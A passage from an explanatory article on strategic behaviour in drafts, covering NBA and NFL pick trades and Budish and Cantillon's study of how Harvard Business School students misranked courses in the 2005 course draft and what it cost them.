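If Givony's report is right, Boston picked Thybulle at 20 for what Philadelphia would trade for him, regardless of where Boston ranked him. The simple theory leaves out this kind of insincere choice.

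### What football trades show

Massey and Thaler collected 1,078 trades of NFL picks made between 1983 and 2008. They excluded trades that included players and used 407 of the rest to work out what teams give up for an earlier pick. In trades involving only the current year's picks, teams valued the fifth pick at about two-thirds of the first, the tenth at about half, and the last pick of the first round at about a fifth.

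They then compared these prices with the surplus each player turned out to provide, which they estimated as the cost of a veteran with the same record minus the drafted player's pay. The first pick brought the best player on average, but his pay was so high that the surplus was lower than for any other first-round pick. The surplus rose through the round and peaked near the start of the second.

Teams were also poor at telling similar players apart. A player did better than the next one drafted at his position only 52 per cent of the time. Massey and Thaler also compared 221 players whom teams had traded up to get with 3,409 others, and found no statistically significant difference in how well they did relative to their place in the draft. The first group should have done better if teams had traded up because they had spotted something their rivals had missed.

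It is unclear whether teams that trade up for a player know more about him than their rivals do. Hersch and Pelkowski (2016), in *Are there too few trades during the NFL draft?*, found that players whom teams had traded up for were more likely to succeed than others drafted in the same position. But Chandrakumaran, in a thesis on the value of draft picks, found that players performed in line with their pick number whether or not teams had traded the pick.

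Massey and Thaler suggest that teams trade up too readily partly because of false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's opinions. A team that makes this mistake will overestimate the risk of losing its favourite player, so it will take him too early or trade up when it could have waited. If this is common, teams may choose sincerely even when they could gain by waiting. But the study measured what teams traded for picks, and false consensus is only one of several explanations it offers for the results.

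The two authors advise teams to trade down. They compared each first-round pick with the pairs of later picks it could have been traded for, a total of 8,526 possible trades. The two later players together started more games 74 per cent of the time, which is not very surprising when two players are compared with one. In a stricter test that counted only the better of the two, the team trading down came out ahead 48 per cent of the time and behind 40 per cent. These figures cover games started and selections for the league's all-star game.

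Later researchers have questioned the advice more than the data. Brill and Wyner's *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function* (2024) found the same pattern in data from 2013 to 2023, but argued that giving up a lot for a top pick can be rational if a team wants the best chance of an elite player rather than the best value on average. Nathanson's *Exploring the Evolution of the NFL Draft Pick Trade Market Over Time* (2024) examined forty years of trades and found that teams now trade more often, but that the extra value they place on early picks has not clearly fallen.

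Brill and Wyner's objection probably matters even more in basketball than in football. An NBA team has only five players on the court and fifteen on its roster, so one star can change it in a way few football players can. Philadelphia's mistake in 2017 may have been misjudging Fultz rather than trading up for the first pick.

Trading doesn't always solve this problem, either. Hobbs and Singh (2022), in *The endowment effect and the trading of draft picks*, studied the NBA, the NFL and the National Hockey League and found strong evidence overall that teams overvalue picks they already own. A team that wants to move down may therefore struggle to find a partner willing to give up enough. It must then either take its favourite now or gamble that he will still be available later.

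### Why insincere choices are hard to detect

The record of a draft cannot prove that a team chose insincerely, because any series of picks would be sincere if the team ranked those players in the order it took them and above everyone else. For example, a team that takes a guard in the first round and a centre in the second may have liked the guard better, or it may have liked the centre better and gambled that he would still be available in the second round.

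Comparing picks with mock drafts doesn't settle whether teams choose insincerely. Forecasters strongly expected Fultz to go first in 2017, so if Boston had kept the first pick and taken Tatum, its choice might have looked insincere even though he was its favourite. Teams also choose some players for other teams, as Boston did with Thybulle. Fisher and Montague note that in the second round, where players negotiate their contracts, teams sometimes take a player "out of order" because he will accept certain terms.

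Players' careers are even weaker evidence of what teams thought on draft night. Tatum became a star and Fultz did not, but that doesn't show which of them Boston ranked first in June 2017. Early picks may also get more chances to play because teams have invested more in them. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) recommends judging a choice by the information available at the time, and calls archived consensus rankings especially valuable for this. To test sincerity properly, researchers would also need each team's private ranking from draft night, and preferably its estimates of how long each player would remain available, but teams have little reason to release either.

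### How prospects steer where they go

Like a team that hides its ranking, a player can benefit in the draft from withholding information. A prospect who wants to join a particular team can refuse to work out for the others. If they are less sure how good he is, they may pass him over, and he may still be available when his preferred team chooses. He could also show his medical records only to that team, leaving the others to guess how serious an old injury was.

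Thybulle seems to have done this in 2019. NBC Sports Philadelphia reported that he left early from the combine, the league's testing event for prospects, and held no private workouts, amid rumours that a team had promised to take him. According to Crossing Broad, he later said that Philadelphia had shown interest early and that he had decided to trust it and "shut things down".

A prospect can't stop other teams from drafting him, and refusing to work out for them can reveal which team he expects to join. Philadelphia did get Thybulle, but it had to give up the 33rd pick. His absence from other teams' workouts may have helped Boston guess that Philadelphia wanted him.

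## How to gain by misranking courses at Harvard

A Harvard student can gain in much the same way as a team that leaves its favourite player for later, but needs to know much less. The student only has to guess which courses will fill up and, for some purposes, when, whereas a team has to guess what particular rivals want.

### Run-out times

Budish and Cantillon model a class so large that each student is a negligible part of it. Each course has seats for a given fraction of the class. Every student takes the same number of courses, with at most one seat in each. Students have responsive preferences, and they know how tastes are distributed across the class but not what any particular classmate wants.

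A course's run-out time is the point in the draft when a student takes its last seat. Round one lasts from time 0 to time 1, round two from 1 to 2, and so on. A course that runs out at 0.8 fills when four-fifths of the students have had their first turn. A student a tenth of the way down the random order has turns at 0.1, 1.9, 2.1 and so on. They get a course if the computer requests it for them before the course runs out.

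No single student can change when a course fills up. *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"* (Budish and Cantillon, 2011) shows that the lists of the whole class determine exactly when each course runs out of seats, and the lottery only decides which students choose early enough to get one.

The model approximates a class of about 900 students. One student could take a twelfth of the seats in the smallest Harvard course in 2005, but most courses were much larger.

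### An example with four courses

In Budish and Cantillon's first example, students take two courses each, and each of four courses has seats for two-thirds of the class. In a class of 900, that means 600 seats per course. There are three groups of 300 students:

- Group A ranks the courses 1, 2, 3, 4.
- Group B ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4.
- Group C ranks them 1, 3, 4, 2.

Suppose everyone ranks the courses honestly. In round one, groups A and C take all 600 seats in course 1, and group B takes 300 seats in course 2. In round two, group A takes the other 300 seats in course 2. Group B would like course 1, but it is full, so groups B and C take course 3. Groups A and C get their two favourites, and group B gets its first and third choices.

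Now suppose one student in group B lists course 1 first because it will fill sooner than course 2. That student is almost certain to get course 1 in round one and can still get course 2 in round two, because course 2 does not fill until the end of that round.

Everyone else in group B has the same reason to do this. If they all do, the whole class requests course 1 in round one, and its seats run out two-thirds of the way through the round. The last 300 students in the order miss it.

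| Group | Everyone honest | Group B lists course 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 (two-thirds chance) or 2 and 3 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 (two-thirds chance) or 2 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 (two-thirds chance) or 3 and 4 |

The result is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no student can do better by changing only their own list. A student in group B who went back to an honest list would get courses 2 and 3 for certain. The dishonest list gives either the same pair or a better one, so it is the right choice whatever the student's attitude to risk and however strongly they prefer one course to another.

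Group B's gain harms the other two groups, whose members now miss course 1 a third of the time. This is what Budish and Cantillon call congestion, in which popular courses fill sooner because students overstate how much they want them.

### The simple manipulation

Budish and Cantillon also give a more general method. A student who needs ten courses lists their ten favourites, putting those that may run out above those that never do and keeping their true order within each group. In the model, this list never leaves the student worse off than an honest one, whatever their place in the random order. The student needs to know which courses may run out but doesn't need to know when they will.

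The recipe works because a failed request does not use up a turn, so a student with ten turns will always reach at least the tenth course on their list. A course that never runs out is safe anywhere in the top ten, and putting it near the top wastes an early turn.

For example, suppose a student needs three courses and their true preferences are, in order, Tax, Venture Capital, Negotiation and Marketing. Venture Capital runs out at the end of round one and Negotiation at the end of round two, while Tax and Marketing never run out. If the student ranks the courses honestly, they get Tax, Negotiation and Marketing. If they move Tax down to third place, they get Venture Capital, Negotiation and Tax, so they have their second choice instead of their fourth.

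The proof in the web appendix follows the same steps for any number of courses. Moving Tax down brings the requests below it forward by one round. This either changes nothing or gives the student one more course from their true top ten and one fewer from outside it, since they have one turn fewer for courses further down the list. That exchange is an improvement under any responsive preferences. The student can then move the next course that never runs out to just above Tax, and so on. No step leaves the student worse off, so the final list doesn't either.

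A student could even leave Tax off the list, since it will still have seats at the add/drop stage. Budish and Cantillon use this possibility to work out what a student's best list must look like. In equilibrium, if a course in the student's true top ten may run out, the student lists it above all the courses that never do, unless they are sure to get it from a lower place or could not get it even from a higher one.

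The guarantee holds only if the student knows which courses are safe to rank lower. A student who wrongly thinks a course is safe may move it down and lose it, and may not get it back through add/drop. An old guide in The Harbus warns students that the best courses fill up and that they "cannot rely on the Add-Drop process" to get a seat.

In a real class, a student who takes a seat in a popular course displaces a classmate, who may then take a seat the student wanted later. This should rarely matter among hundreds of students. Timetable clashes, which the model doesn't include, are probably a bigger problem. If a student's favourite course meets at the same time as a more popular one, ranking the popular one higher could make them lose the favourite.

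The recipe also leaves much undecided. The 456 students who answered the May 2005 poll and later took part in the July draft named 2,280 favourites in total, 1,744 of which could run out in July. The recipe doesn't help a student whose ten favourites may all run out, because it returns the student's true ranking.

### Why a large class does not remove the incentive

In some markets, participants have less reason to misreport as their number grows. For example, when all the winners in an auction pay the same price, a bidder can gain by bidding less than an item is worth to them only if the low bid brings down the price, which one bidder among thousands can rarely do. A Harvard student, however, gains by choosing which turn to use for which course. This doesn't require influencing the market, so it works just as well when there are many students.

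In the four-course example, the gain is larger in a bigger class. Suppose there are three students, one from each group, and two seats in each course. If the student from group B lists course 1 first, three students compete for two seats, so that student has a two-thirds chance of getting one. In a class of 900, if only one student in group B is dishonest, 601 students compete for 600 seats, so the chance is 600 in 601. A student who misses course 1 still gets courses 2 and 3, as with an honest list.

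Budish and Cantillon (2007), in *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, an early version of their study, reported that the incentive does not vanish in large markets. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"*, prove this formally using the same example. They call a rule strategy-proof in the large if the most that anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. They assume that a participant knows how common each kind of report is, but not exactly what everyone will report.

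The single-price auction meets this standard, but the Harvard draft does not. As the class grows, a student's chance of getting course 1 approaches certainty if they list it first and zero if they list it second. Course 2 will very probably be available either way. Azevedo and Budish add that a student in group B gains from the false list no matter how strongly they prefer course 2. A larger class may even make it easier to strategize, because individual quirks tend to average out, making demand more predictable.

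### When honesty is an equilibrium

Honest lists are an equilibrium if all students rank the courses identically. Each student's favourite remaining course is then also the next to fill, so no one can safely leave it for a later round. Honest picks are also an equilibrium in a live draft if all the teams rank the players identically.

Ranking courses honestly is also an equilibrium if the courses that run out are all equally in demand at every rank, and everyone prefers them to the courses that don't. The courses that run out then fill at the same speed, so none is more urgent to request than another.

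The web appendix combines the two cases. Students may agree on which courses belong in the top tier, which in the second and so on, as long as demand is evenly spread within each tier. Suppose the top tier has four courses, each with seats for half the class. If everyone ranks courses honestly, all four fill at the end of round two, and every student gets their two favourites among them. No one can get a third, because no seats are left.

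The problem arises because students only partly agree on which courses they want. In the four-course example, groups A and B both want courses 1 and 2, but group C wants course 1 and has little interest in course 2. Course 1 therefore fills faster, so group B can wait to choose its favourite, course 2.

Harvard's students seem to have been in this position in 2005. Budish and Cantillon compared demand over time for 83 courses, 36 of which had filled in the May trial run. The school marked sixteen of those 36 as full but less than one time oversubscribed, and two as five times oversubscribed. Students clearly did not all want the same courses, but their demand was far from even.

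### Ordering popular courses against each other

A student who moves one popular course above another is more likely to get the first but may lose the second, which may be the better course. Budish and Cantillon show that moving a single course on a list changes the final schedule by at most one course. The student's requests under the old and new lists are never more than one round apart, and they return to the same rounds as soon as the student gets a course under one list but misses it under the other.

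Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on when the courses run out, how much the student values each one, and how much risk they will accept. Students have to submit their lists before the lottery, so the same list has to work for every possible place in the order. Under the proxy draft that Budish and Cantillon later proposed, a computer would make these decisions once the order was known.

A second example shows that run-out times depend on what students expect one another to do. Students again take two courses each. Courses 1, 2 and 3 each have seats for 40 per cent of the class, and the other courses have plenty.

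| Share of the class | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1, 2, others |
| 25 per cent | 2, 1, others |
| 30 per cent | 3, others |
| 10 per cent | 3, 1, others |
| 10 per cent | 3, 2, others |

Half the class likes course 3 best, so course 3 fills in round one if everyone is honest. A student who likes course 3 best and course 1 second would miss course 3 by listing course 1 first, so this student should be honest. The other students have no reason to lie either.

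Now suppose everyone in the two smallest groups lists course 3 second instead. Only 30 per cent of the class requests it in round one, so it still has seats in round two, enough for half of the students who then want one. Courses 1 and 2 are nearly full after round one, with seats for only a fifth of the students who request them in round two. A student with the ranking 3, 1, others now has this choice:

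- Listing course 1 first brings course 1 for certain and course 3 half the time.
- Listing course 3 first brings course 3 for certain and course 1 a fifth of the time.

Suppose a student values course 3 at 10, course 1 at 8 and any other course at 2. The misranked list is then worth 14 on average and the honest list 13.2, so the student should misrank, as the rest of the group does. If course 1 is worth only 5 to the student, the honest list is better, averaging 12.6 against 11 for the misranked list.

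With the first set of values, and similar values for students who rank course 3 first and course 2 second, the draft has two equilibria. Course 3 fills before the other two in one equilibrium and after them in the other, even though the students' tastes are the same in both. A student therefore has to predict other students' lists, not just their tastes. A wrong guess can leave the student worse off. For example, a student who lists course 1 first while everyone else is honest is sure to lose course 3.

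Harvard's trial run probably helped students form similar expectations. In 2005, second-year students quoted in The Harbus advised the class below them to use the preliminary lottery results, which they called "pretty accurate".

Students can predict which courses will fill more easily than when. Budish and Cantillon prove that a course fills in every equilibrium if it has fewer seats than students who have it in their true top ten. The simple manipulation requires knowing only which courses will fill, so it is safer than changing the order of popular courses relative to each other.

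### How strategic lists can hurt everyone

In the four-course example, one group gained what others lost. Budish and Cantillon give another example, in which strategic lists can leave the whole class worse off. Each student takes two courses. Course 1 has seats for 60 per cent of the class, course 2 has seats for 80 per cent, and other courses have plenty of seats.

- Group D, 30 per cent of the class, ranks the courses 1, 2, others.
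- Group E, 40 per cent, ranks them 2, 1, others.
- Group F, 30 per cent, ranks them 2, others.

Suppose everyone in group D lists course 2 first, hoping that course 1 will still have seats in round two. The whole class now requests course 2 in round one, and its seats run out when 80 per cent of the students have had their turn.

A group D student's courses depend on the lottery. Those in the last fifth of the order miss course 2 and take course 1 instead. Those in the first 14 per cent get course 2, but the snake order puts them at the end of round two, when course 1 is already full. Everyone in between gets both. Oddly, the students with the earliest first turns do worst, because they miss course 1, their favourite.

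| Group | Everyone honest | Group D lists course 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| D | Both: 33%; only course 1: 67% | Both: 66%; only course 1: 20%; only course 2: 14% |
| E | Both: 75%; only course 2: 25% | Both: 66%; only course 1: 20%; only course 2: 14% |
| F | Course 2: 100% | Course 2: 80%; neither: 20% |

A student in group D who has only course 2 would now like to swap it for course 1, and a student in group E who has only course 1 would like to swap it for course 2. Harvard's add/drop stage does not arrange swaps, so both would keep the course they like less. Economists call this outcome ex-post inefficient because, after the draft, some students could still gain by trading without making anyone else worse off.

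Groups E and F are also worse off before the lottery, whatever values they place on the courses. Students in group D get both courses more often but sometimes lose their favourite. Budish and Cantillon suppose that group D values the two courses together at 4, course 1 with some other course at 3.4, and course 2 with some other course at 0.8. Its members then average about 3.42, compared with 3.6 if everyone were honest. But if just one student in group D returned to an honest list, that student would get course 1 with some other course, worth 3.4, so no one has a reason to change back.

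With these values, honesty is also an equilibrium, since no student gains by misranking if everyone else is honest. A student in group D who listed course 2 first would then average only 3.2. In the earlier live draft with three teams, by contrast, at least one team always had a reason to abandon sincere choices.

The example depends on a narrow margin, 3.42 against 3.4, so it shows only that everyone can lose. Budish and Cantillon think missed trades are likely when students have overlapping tastes, are fairly willing to take risks, and value the courses at stake about equally.

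Missed trades don't arise if students rank honestly in equilibrium or if they have lexicographic preferences, meaning that they would not accept even a slightly lower chance of getting their favourite course in return for any improvement further down the list. Such students move a course down only when they are sure to get it anyway or have no hope of getting it.

### Whether there is "no way to game it"

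In 2023 Finnegan told first-year students that "there is no way to game it", because some courses will always be more popular than others and seats and hours are limited. This explains why some students will be disappointed, but not why they should rank honestly. The shortage of seats is what gives students a reason to misrank courses, since there would be nothing to game if every course had room for everyone who wanted it.

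The school shares demand figures before students finish their rankings, which also gives students most of the information they need for the simple manipulation. Finnegan used data on how quickly courses had filled the year before to help choose which ones to recommend. A student who preferred a course that never fills to one that usually does could safely have ranked the more popular course higher, as long as the two didn't clash.

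No list can guarantee a seat in a course that fills early in round one. Some students also have nothing to gain from misranking. For example, a student whose favourite course is the most popular in the school already puts it first on an honest list.

Other contributors to the newspaper have assumed that students rank strategically. The Harbus' *The Agony of Choice*, a comic guide to the process, describes students redoing their rankings while "trying to second-guess the course picks of all 899 of your classmates". It also describes them criticizing popular courses to put others off. In the model, discouraging a few classmates would free too few seats to matter, but second-guessing the whole class is the right approach.

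Some schools openly recommend misranking. Georgetown Law's *Course Ranking Strategies for Use During Pre-Registration* advises students to give their highest priorities to the courses they want most or that are "most likely to close", and directs them to a report on how courses filled in the past. At Georgetown, a student who ranks a course higher generally has priority over a classmate of the same standing who ranks it lower, whereas at Harvard a low ranking hurts a student only by delaying the request. But students gain under both rules if they know which courses will fill.

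Students who believe the draft can't be gamed may lose out to those who game it. Suppose that in the four-course example half of group B holds this belief and ranks honestly, while the other half lists course 1 first. The honest students all get courses 2 and 3. The others have an 80 per cent chance of getting courses 1 and 2, and otherwise also get 2 and 3.

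## What Harvard students did, and what it cost them

Students at Harvard ranked courses strategically in 2005, much as the theory predicts, and this probably left most of them with worse schedules. The evidence comes from Budish and Cantillon, who had the lists that students submitted and, for half the class, a record of which courses those students said they really wanted. Researchers can rarely get such data outside a laboratory.

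### Four sets of rankings

The school gave Budish and Cantillon the rankings from its May poll, its trial run and the July draft. The two economists also ran their own survey in January 2006, after the second semester's add/drop stage but before second-semester courses began.

| Date | What students did | Students | Average number of courses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2005 | Named five favourites in a voluntary poll | 460 | 5 |
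| Mid-May 2005 | Submitted lists for the compulsory trial run | 922 | 22.3 |
| July 2005 | Submitted the lists that counted | 916 | 22.0 |
| January 2006 | Ranked up to thirty favourites in the researchers' survey | 163 | 17.5 |

In the January survey, Budish and Cantillon asked students to rank courses by true preference, whether or not they had got into them. The school had also asked for true preferences in the May poll. Of the 460 students who answered the poll, 456 submitted a July list, and most of the results concern those 456.

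Budish and Cantillon assume that the May answers were honest and that each July list was a best response to everyone else's. Each assumption is hard to test alone. If a student's July list doesn't fit their May answers, the student may have answered the poll dishonestly, chosen a poor strategy, or changed their mind in between.

### How to tell strategy from changed tastes

A student who leaves Negotiation out of their five favourites in May and puts it first in July may be ranking strategically or may just have come to like it more. Personal changes of mind should roughly cancel out across a class, so Budish and Cantillon looked at total demand for each course. Total demand might also shift because students hear something new about a course, or because enthusiasm for it spreads among classmates. But such a shift should last, whereas strategic demand should disappear by January, when rankings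 no longer affected who got a seat.

They compared the rankings of 83 courses, using a version of a standard rank test that allows for lists of different lengths. Between May and July, demand changed significantly for 41 courses, or 49 per cent. Between May and January, it changed for only 13, or 16 per cent, although eight months had passed. The changes also went in different directions:

| Demand in the trial run | Courses | July compared with May | January compared with May |
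|---|---|---|---|
| Not full | 47 | 26 lower, none higher | 3 lower, 1 higher |
| Full, less than one time oversubscribed | 16 | 7 lower, none higher | 2 lower, none higher |
| One time oversubscribed | 8 | 1 lower, none higher | 2 lower, none higher |
| Two to five times oversubscribed | 12 | None lower, 7 higher | 1 lower, 4 higher |

In July, students ranked the most oversubscribed courses higher than they had in May, and ranked many courses with seats to spare lower. By January, demand for most of the courses was close to its May level again. If the July change had come from enthusiasm spreading among students, it should still have been visible in January.

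The drop from 49 to 16 per cent in the January comparison may partly reflect the small sample, because only 163 students took part and real changes are harder to detect with fewer answers. Four of the five courses with higher demand in January were also among the twelve most oversubscribed, which suggests that some of the enthusiasm for popular courses was real and lasting.

The trial run took place only ten days after the poll, so students had little time to change their minds. In the web appendix to the published article, Budish and Cantillon repeat their main calculations with the trial lists instead of the July ones and find a similar gap between honest and submitted rankings. It isn't clear why students would misrank courses in a trial that allocated no seats, though they may have been rehearsing for July.

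### How well individual students played

The test of individual lists uses a condition that every best list must meet. Among a student's top ten courses, those that may run out must rank above those that never do, except where the student is sure to get a course anyway or has no chance of getting it.

Budish and Cantillon ran the July lists through 10,000 random orders to find which courses could run out. They then checked the 1,744 favourites from the May poll that were for those courses. Only 97, belonging to 81 students, broke the condition. The other 375 students, or 82.2 per cent, submitted lists consistent with a best response.

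In all 97 cases the student had moved the course down since May. In 59 of them they had left it off the July list, which looks more like a change of mind than a bad strategy.

Another explanation, which fits 30 cases, is that the trial run slightly misled students. In 20 of them, a course looked safe in the trial but could run out in July, so students who moved it down unknowingly took a risk. In the other 10, a course looked popular in the trial but turned out to have room, and students needlessly ranked it above one that could run out.

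Some cases fit both explanations, and 22 fit neither. Ten of the 22 involved the same course, the only one that was at one time oversubscribed in the trial and was in lower demand in July than in May. Budish and Cantillon suspect that students had heard something about the course that isn't in the data.

The 82.2 per cent figure shows that few students made an obvious mistake, not that four-fifths of them gamed the draft. A student whose five favourites could all run out would pass the test with an honest list, and about three-quarters of the favourites named in May were courses that could run out. The test also ignores how students ordered the popular courses, which is the harder decision. The change in demand across the class is better evidence that students misranked courses.

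The published study uses a broader condition, which more lists violate. It treats students as having changed their minds about the 141 courses they dropped and the 42 they demoted, so it ignores their May rankings of those courses. It leaves the dropped courses out of the students' true rankings and places the demoted ones according to the July lists.

### Whether the May poll was honest

The poll did not directly affect which seats a student received, and Budish and Cantillon see no compelling reason for students to have ignored the request to answer honestly. But the school used the results to adjust course sizes, so students had something to gain from their answers.

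Suppose a student's favourite course always had room and their second favourite usually ran out. The student could name only courses likely to fill, to encourage the school to add seats there. If many students did this, the May answers would already exaggerate demand for popular courses, and the study would understate how much students misranked in July.

A student might also have hidden a favourite course when answering the poll, because the school showed everyone the results without names. That would make the July lists look more strategic than they were. With 460 answers, though, one student could have had little influence on the results.

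The poll was also voluntary, so the students who answered it may have differed from those who didn't. Budish and Cantillon compared the two groups' July lists and found a significant difference for 7 of 89 courses, when chance alone would produce four or five. The lists don't show what the half of the class that didn't answer really wanted, but there is little sign that the poll attracted an unusual group.

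The limit of five courses is a bigger problem, because a student's schedule has ten. To construct each student's true ranking, Budish and Cantillon put the courses from the May poll first, then added the rest in their July order. For example, if a student named courses A, B, C, D and E in May, in that order, and submitted D, C, F, A, B, E, G, H in July, the constructed true ranking is A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H.

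This method treats each student's ranking below fifth place as honest. If the student preferred G to F but ranked F higher because it was about to fill, the method misses the manipulation. The study therefore probably underestimates how much students misranked courses.

Budish and Cantillon also ran a simulation, reported in the web appendix, that uses no student survey answers. They simulated 1,000 students and 100 courses with 120 seats each. Each student's value for a course was its general quality plus the student's personal taste for it. When students ranked courses strategically, as if general quality counted double, the share who received their favourite course fell from 99.1 to 86.5 per cent. The simulation cannot show what real students did, but it shows that exaggerating demand for popular courses is enough to cause this kind of loss.

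### How much worse the results were

To measure the harm from misranking, Budish and Cantillon simulated the draft with both the July lists and the constructed true rankings. They included only the 456 students from the May poll and reduced the number of seats in each course to match. They ran each version with 10,000 random orders and also simulated the add/drop stage.

In the published study, 82 per cent of students would have received their favourite course if everyone had been honest, but only 63 per cent did with the July lists. In a class of 916, that is a difference of about 170 students.

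The average rank of a student's ten courses also worsened, from 7.66 to 7.99. The best possible average is 5.5, for a student who gets all ten favourites. The change is equivalent to swapping one of the ten courses for one about three places lower on the student's list. That loss is fairly small compared with the fall in the number of students who got their favourite course.

The working paper of 2010 gave higher costs because it didn't correct for changes of taste. The results also depend somewhat on how Budish and Cantillon interpreted lists that broke the best-response condition:

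| Calculation | Received favourite: honest | Received favourite: strategic | Average rank: honest | Average rank: strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published study, main version | 82.2% | 63.3% | 7.66 | 7.99 |
| Trial-run lists instead of July lists | 83.7% | 60.8% | 7.55 | 8.00 |
| All violations treated as changed tastes | 81.8% | 65.0% | 7.67 | 7.86 |
| All violations treated as mistakes | 82.7% | 59.7% | 7.76 | 8.25 |
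| Working paper of 2010 | 82.7% | 59.7% | 7.76 | 8.35 |

The loss of favourites is large in every row. The change in average rank is less certain and shrinks to 0.19 if all the violations were really changes of taste.

The school could not have achieved the results of honest ranking just by asking for it, because many students could still have gained by misranking. The comparison measures how much misranking hurt the class as a whole, and doesn't mean that any one student should have submitted an honest list.

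### Why fewer students got their favourite

Students missed out on their favourite courses mainly because popular courses filled sooner. In the working paper, Budish and Cantillon found that 17 of the 20 courses that were at least one time oversubscribed in the trial filled earlier with the July lists than with honest ones. Only 3 of the other 63 did, and 6 courses filled later because students had moved them down their lists.

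The twelve most oversubscribed courses filled after 2.61 rounds on average, compared with 3.78 if students had ranked courses honestly. For all 37 courses that filled under both the submitted and the honest rankings, the average changed much less, from 6.73 to 6.35 rounds.

Half the students had one of the two most popular courses as their true first choice, but 68 per cent ranked one of them first in July. Both courses filled in round one, and about a quarter of their seats went to students who preferred another course, so some students whose real favourite was one of the two missed it.

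Those students could do nothing to protect themselves, because they had already put their favourite first.

### Swaps that could have helped

Strategic ranking also left some students with seats they would have liked to trade. The add/drop stage did not arrange trades, so Budish and Cantillon used a computer to look for ones in which every student gave up one course and received one they preferred. A trade could involve more than two students. For example, Ana might give a seat to Ben, who gives one to Chloe, who gives one to Ana.

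On average across 100 random orders, students could have exchanged about 15 per cent of the seats. About 84 per cent of students could have taken part in at least one exchange, and 18 per cent could have made three or more. If everyone had ranked courses honestly, there would have been no such exchanges.

Some of the exchanges may not have been real improvements. A student who had gone off a course since May would still appear to want it, since the working paper took the May answers as the truth. Budish and Cantillon therefore repeated the search under stricter conditions:

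| Exchanges counted | Share of seats |
|---|---|
| All that improve on the constructed true rankings | 15% |
| Excluding courses for which a student broke the best-response condition | 12% |
| Only those that fit the kind of risk-taking the theory describes | 7% |
| With both restrictions | 6% |

The lowest figure would still mean more than 500 seats in the full draft. The search may have missed some worthwhile exchanges because it could only find exchanges of one course for another. For example, it could not identify students who would give up their first and fourth choices for their second and third.

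### Comparing schedules from rankings alone

These averages don't show how many students were worse off overall. That is hard to determine because the lottery makes each student's schedule uncertain, and the data include only students' rankings of individual courses, not how much they valued them. Budish and Cantillon therefore first looked for students whose rankings alone were enough to tell whether they were worse off.

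Suppose a student takes two courses and the lottery has three equally likely results. If everyone is honest, the student gets their first and second choices, first and third, or first and fourth. If everyone is strategic, the student gets first and third, second and third, or second and fourth.

The three honest results can be paired with the three strategic ones so that the honest schedule is better in every pair. Getting the first and second choices is better than getting the first and third, the first and third are better than the second and third, and the first and fourth are better than the second and fourth. The student is therefore better off if everyone is honest, regardless of how much the student values each course or feels about risk. This assumes only that the student's preferences are responsive.

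If the last strategic result were the student's second and third choices instead, no such matching would exist, because the rankings don't show whether the student prefers that pair to their first and fourth. Budish and Cantillon would count this student as undecided.

They did the same with 100 honest and 100 strategic schedules for each student. In the working paper, strategic ranking clearly harmed 45 per cent of students and clearly helped about 5 per cent. The result was unclear for nearly half.

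Settling the remaining cases required further assumptions about what students wanted. One possibility is that students care about the average rank of their courses, so that each step down the list matters equally. Another is that their preferences are lexicographic, which means that getting their favourite course takes absolute priority. These assumptions correspond to two measures the school itself used, the average rank of students' courses and the number of students who received their favourite.

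The web appendix to the published study gives lower estimates of the harm than the working paper. This table shows the range across its three alternative treatments of the Harvard data:

| Assumption about students | Better off if all are honest: 2010 | Better off if all are honest: appendix | Better off if all are strategic: 2010 | Better off if all are strategic: appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
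| Responsive preferences only | 45% | 38–41% | 5% | 7–13% |
| Average rank matters, neutral towards risk | 73% | 61–68% | 26% | 31–37% |
| Lexicographic preferences | 90% | 80–89% | 9% | 10–18% |

More students lost than gained under every assumption, but the share who lost depends heavily on how much students cared about their favourite course. That share is nine in ten only if they cared about that course above everything else.

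### Who gained and who lost

The winners tended to be students who mostly liked less popular courses, and the losers tended to like popular ones. By definition, more students like the popular courses, which helps explain why the losers outnumbered the winners.

Strategic ranking also slightly increased the chance of a perfect schedule. In Budish and Cantillon's published figures, 2.2 per cent of students got all ten of their favourites, compared with 1.5 per cent if everyone had been honest. A student who cared only about getting a perfect schedule would therefore prefer that everyone rank strategically. But if students care about average rank and are neutral towards risk or dislike it, the class does better with honest lists. In the published abstract, Budish and Cantillon call the overall effect a "significant welfare loss".

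### Evidence from other ranking systems

The Harvard study covers one class in one year, although Finnegan says students in 2023 still had early demand data to help them rank strategically. No other published study appears to compare students' true preferences with the lists they submitted to a draft of this kind.

The closest later evidence is a computer experiment in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023). The experiment used preferences that students at several professional schools had submitted to a different allocation system. A program started with a student's reported preferences, adjusted the weight on individual courses, and searched for changes that would bring the student a better schedule. When applied to the Harvard draft, the program found significant gains from misreporting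 in every data set.

This suggests that the incentive to misrank isn't limited to the Harvard class of 2005–06. It doesn't show that students would find the same manipulations, because the program had more information than any student would normally have. Budish and colleagues also had to assume that the submitted preferences were honest. They included the Harvard draft to check that their program could find manipulations in a system already known to allow them. Two of the five researchers are founding directors of Cognomos, a company that sells course-allocation software based on a different rule.

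Researchers have studied misranking much more in school admissions, where each child receives only one place. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that laboratory and field studies consistently find widespread strategic behaviour when the rules reward it, often at the expense of less informed families. Much of this evidence concerns immediate acceptance, a rule under which schools fill their places with first-choice applicants before considering anyone else. A child rejected by their first choice can therefore lose a place at their second.

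The survey also describes how school officials under this rule often conclude that families are satisfied because most children got the school at the top of their list, when many families had listed a school they thought they could get. HBS could make a similar mistake if it relied on submitted lists. A student who put their second-favourite course first and got it would count as having received their favourite, even if they then missed the course they liked best.

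People also misrank in different ways. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) assigned parents and students preferences over seven schools, two of which were in high demand. Some participants ranked the popular schools lower than their assigned preferences, apparently to avoid wasting a high position on them, while others ranked them higher. Students were more likely than parents to move the popular schools down.

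At Harvard, ranking a popular course lower to avoid disappointment is usually a mistake, because a failed request does not use up a turn. Most students seem to have understood this in 2005, since demand for the most oversubscribed courses rose or held steady in July.

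## Why a strategy-proof rule can serve students worse

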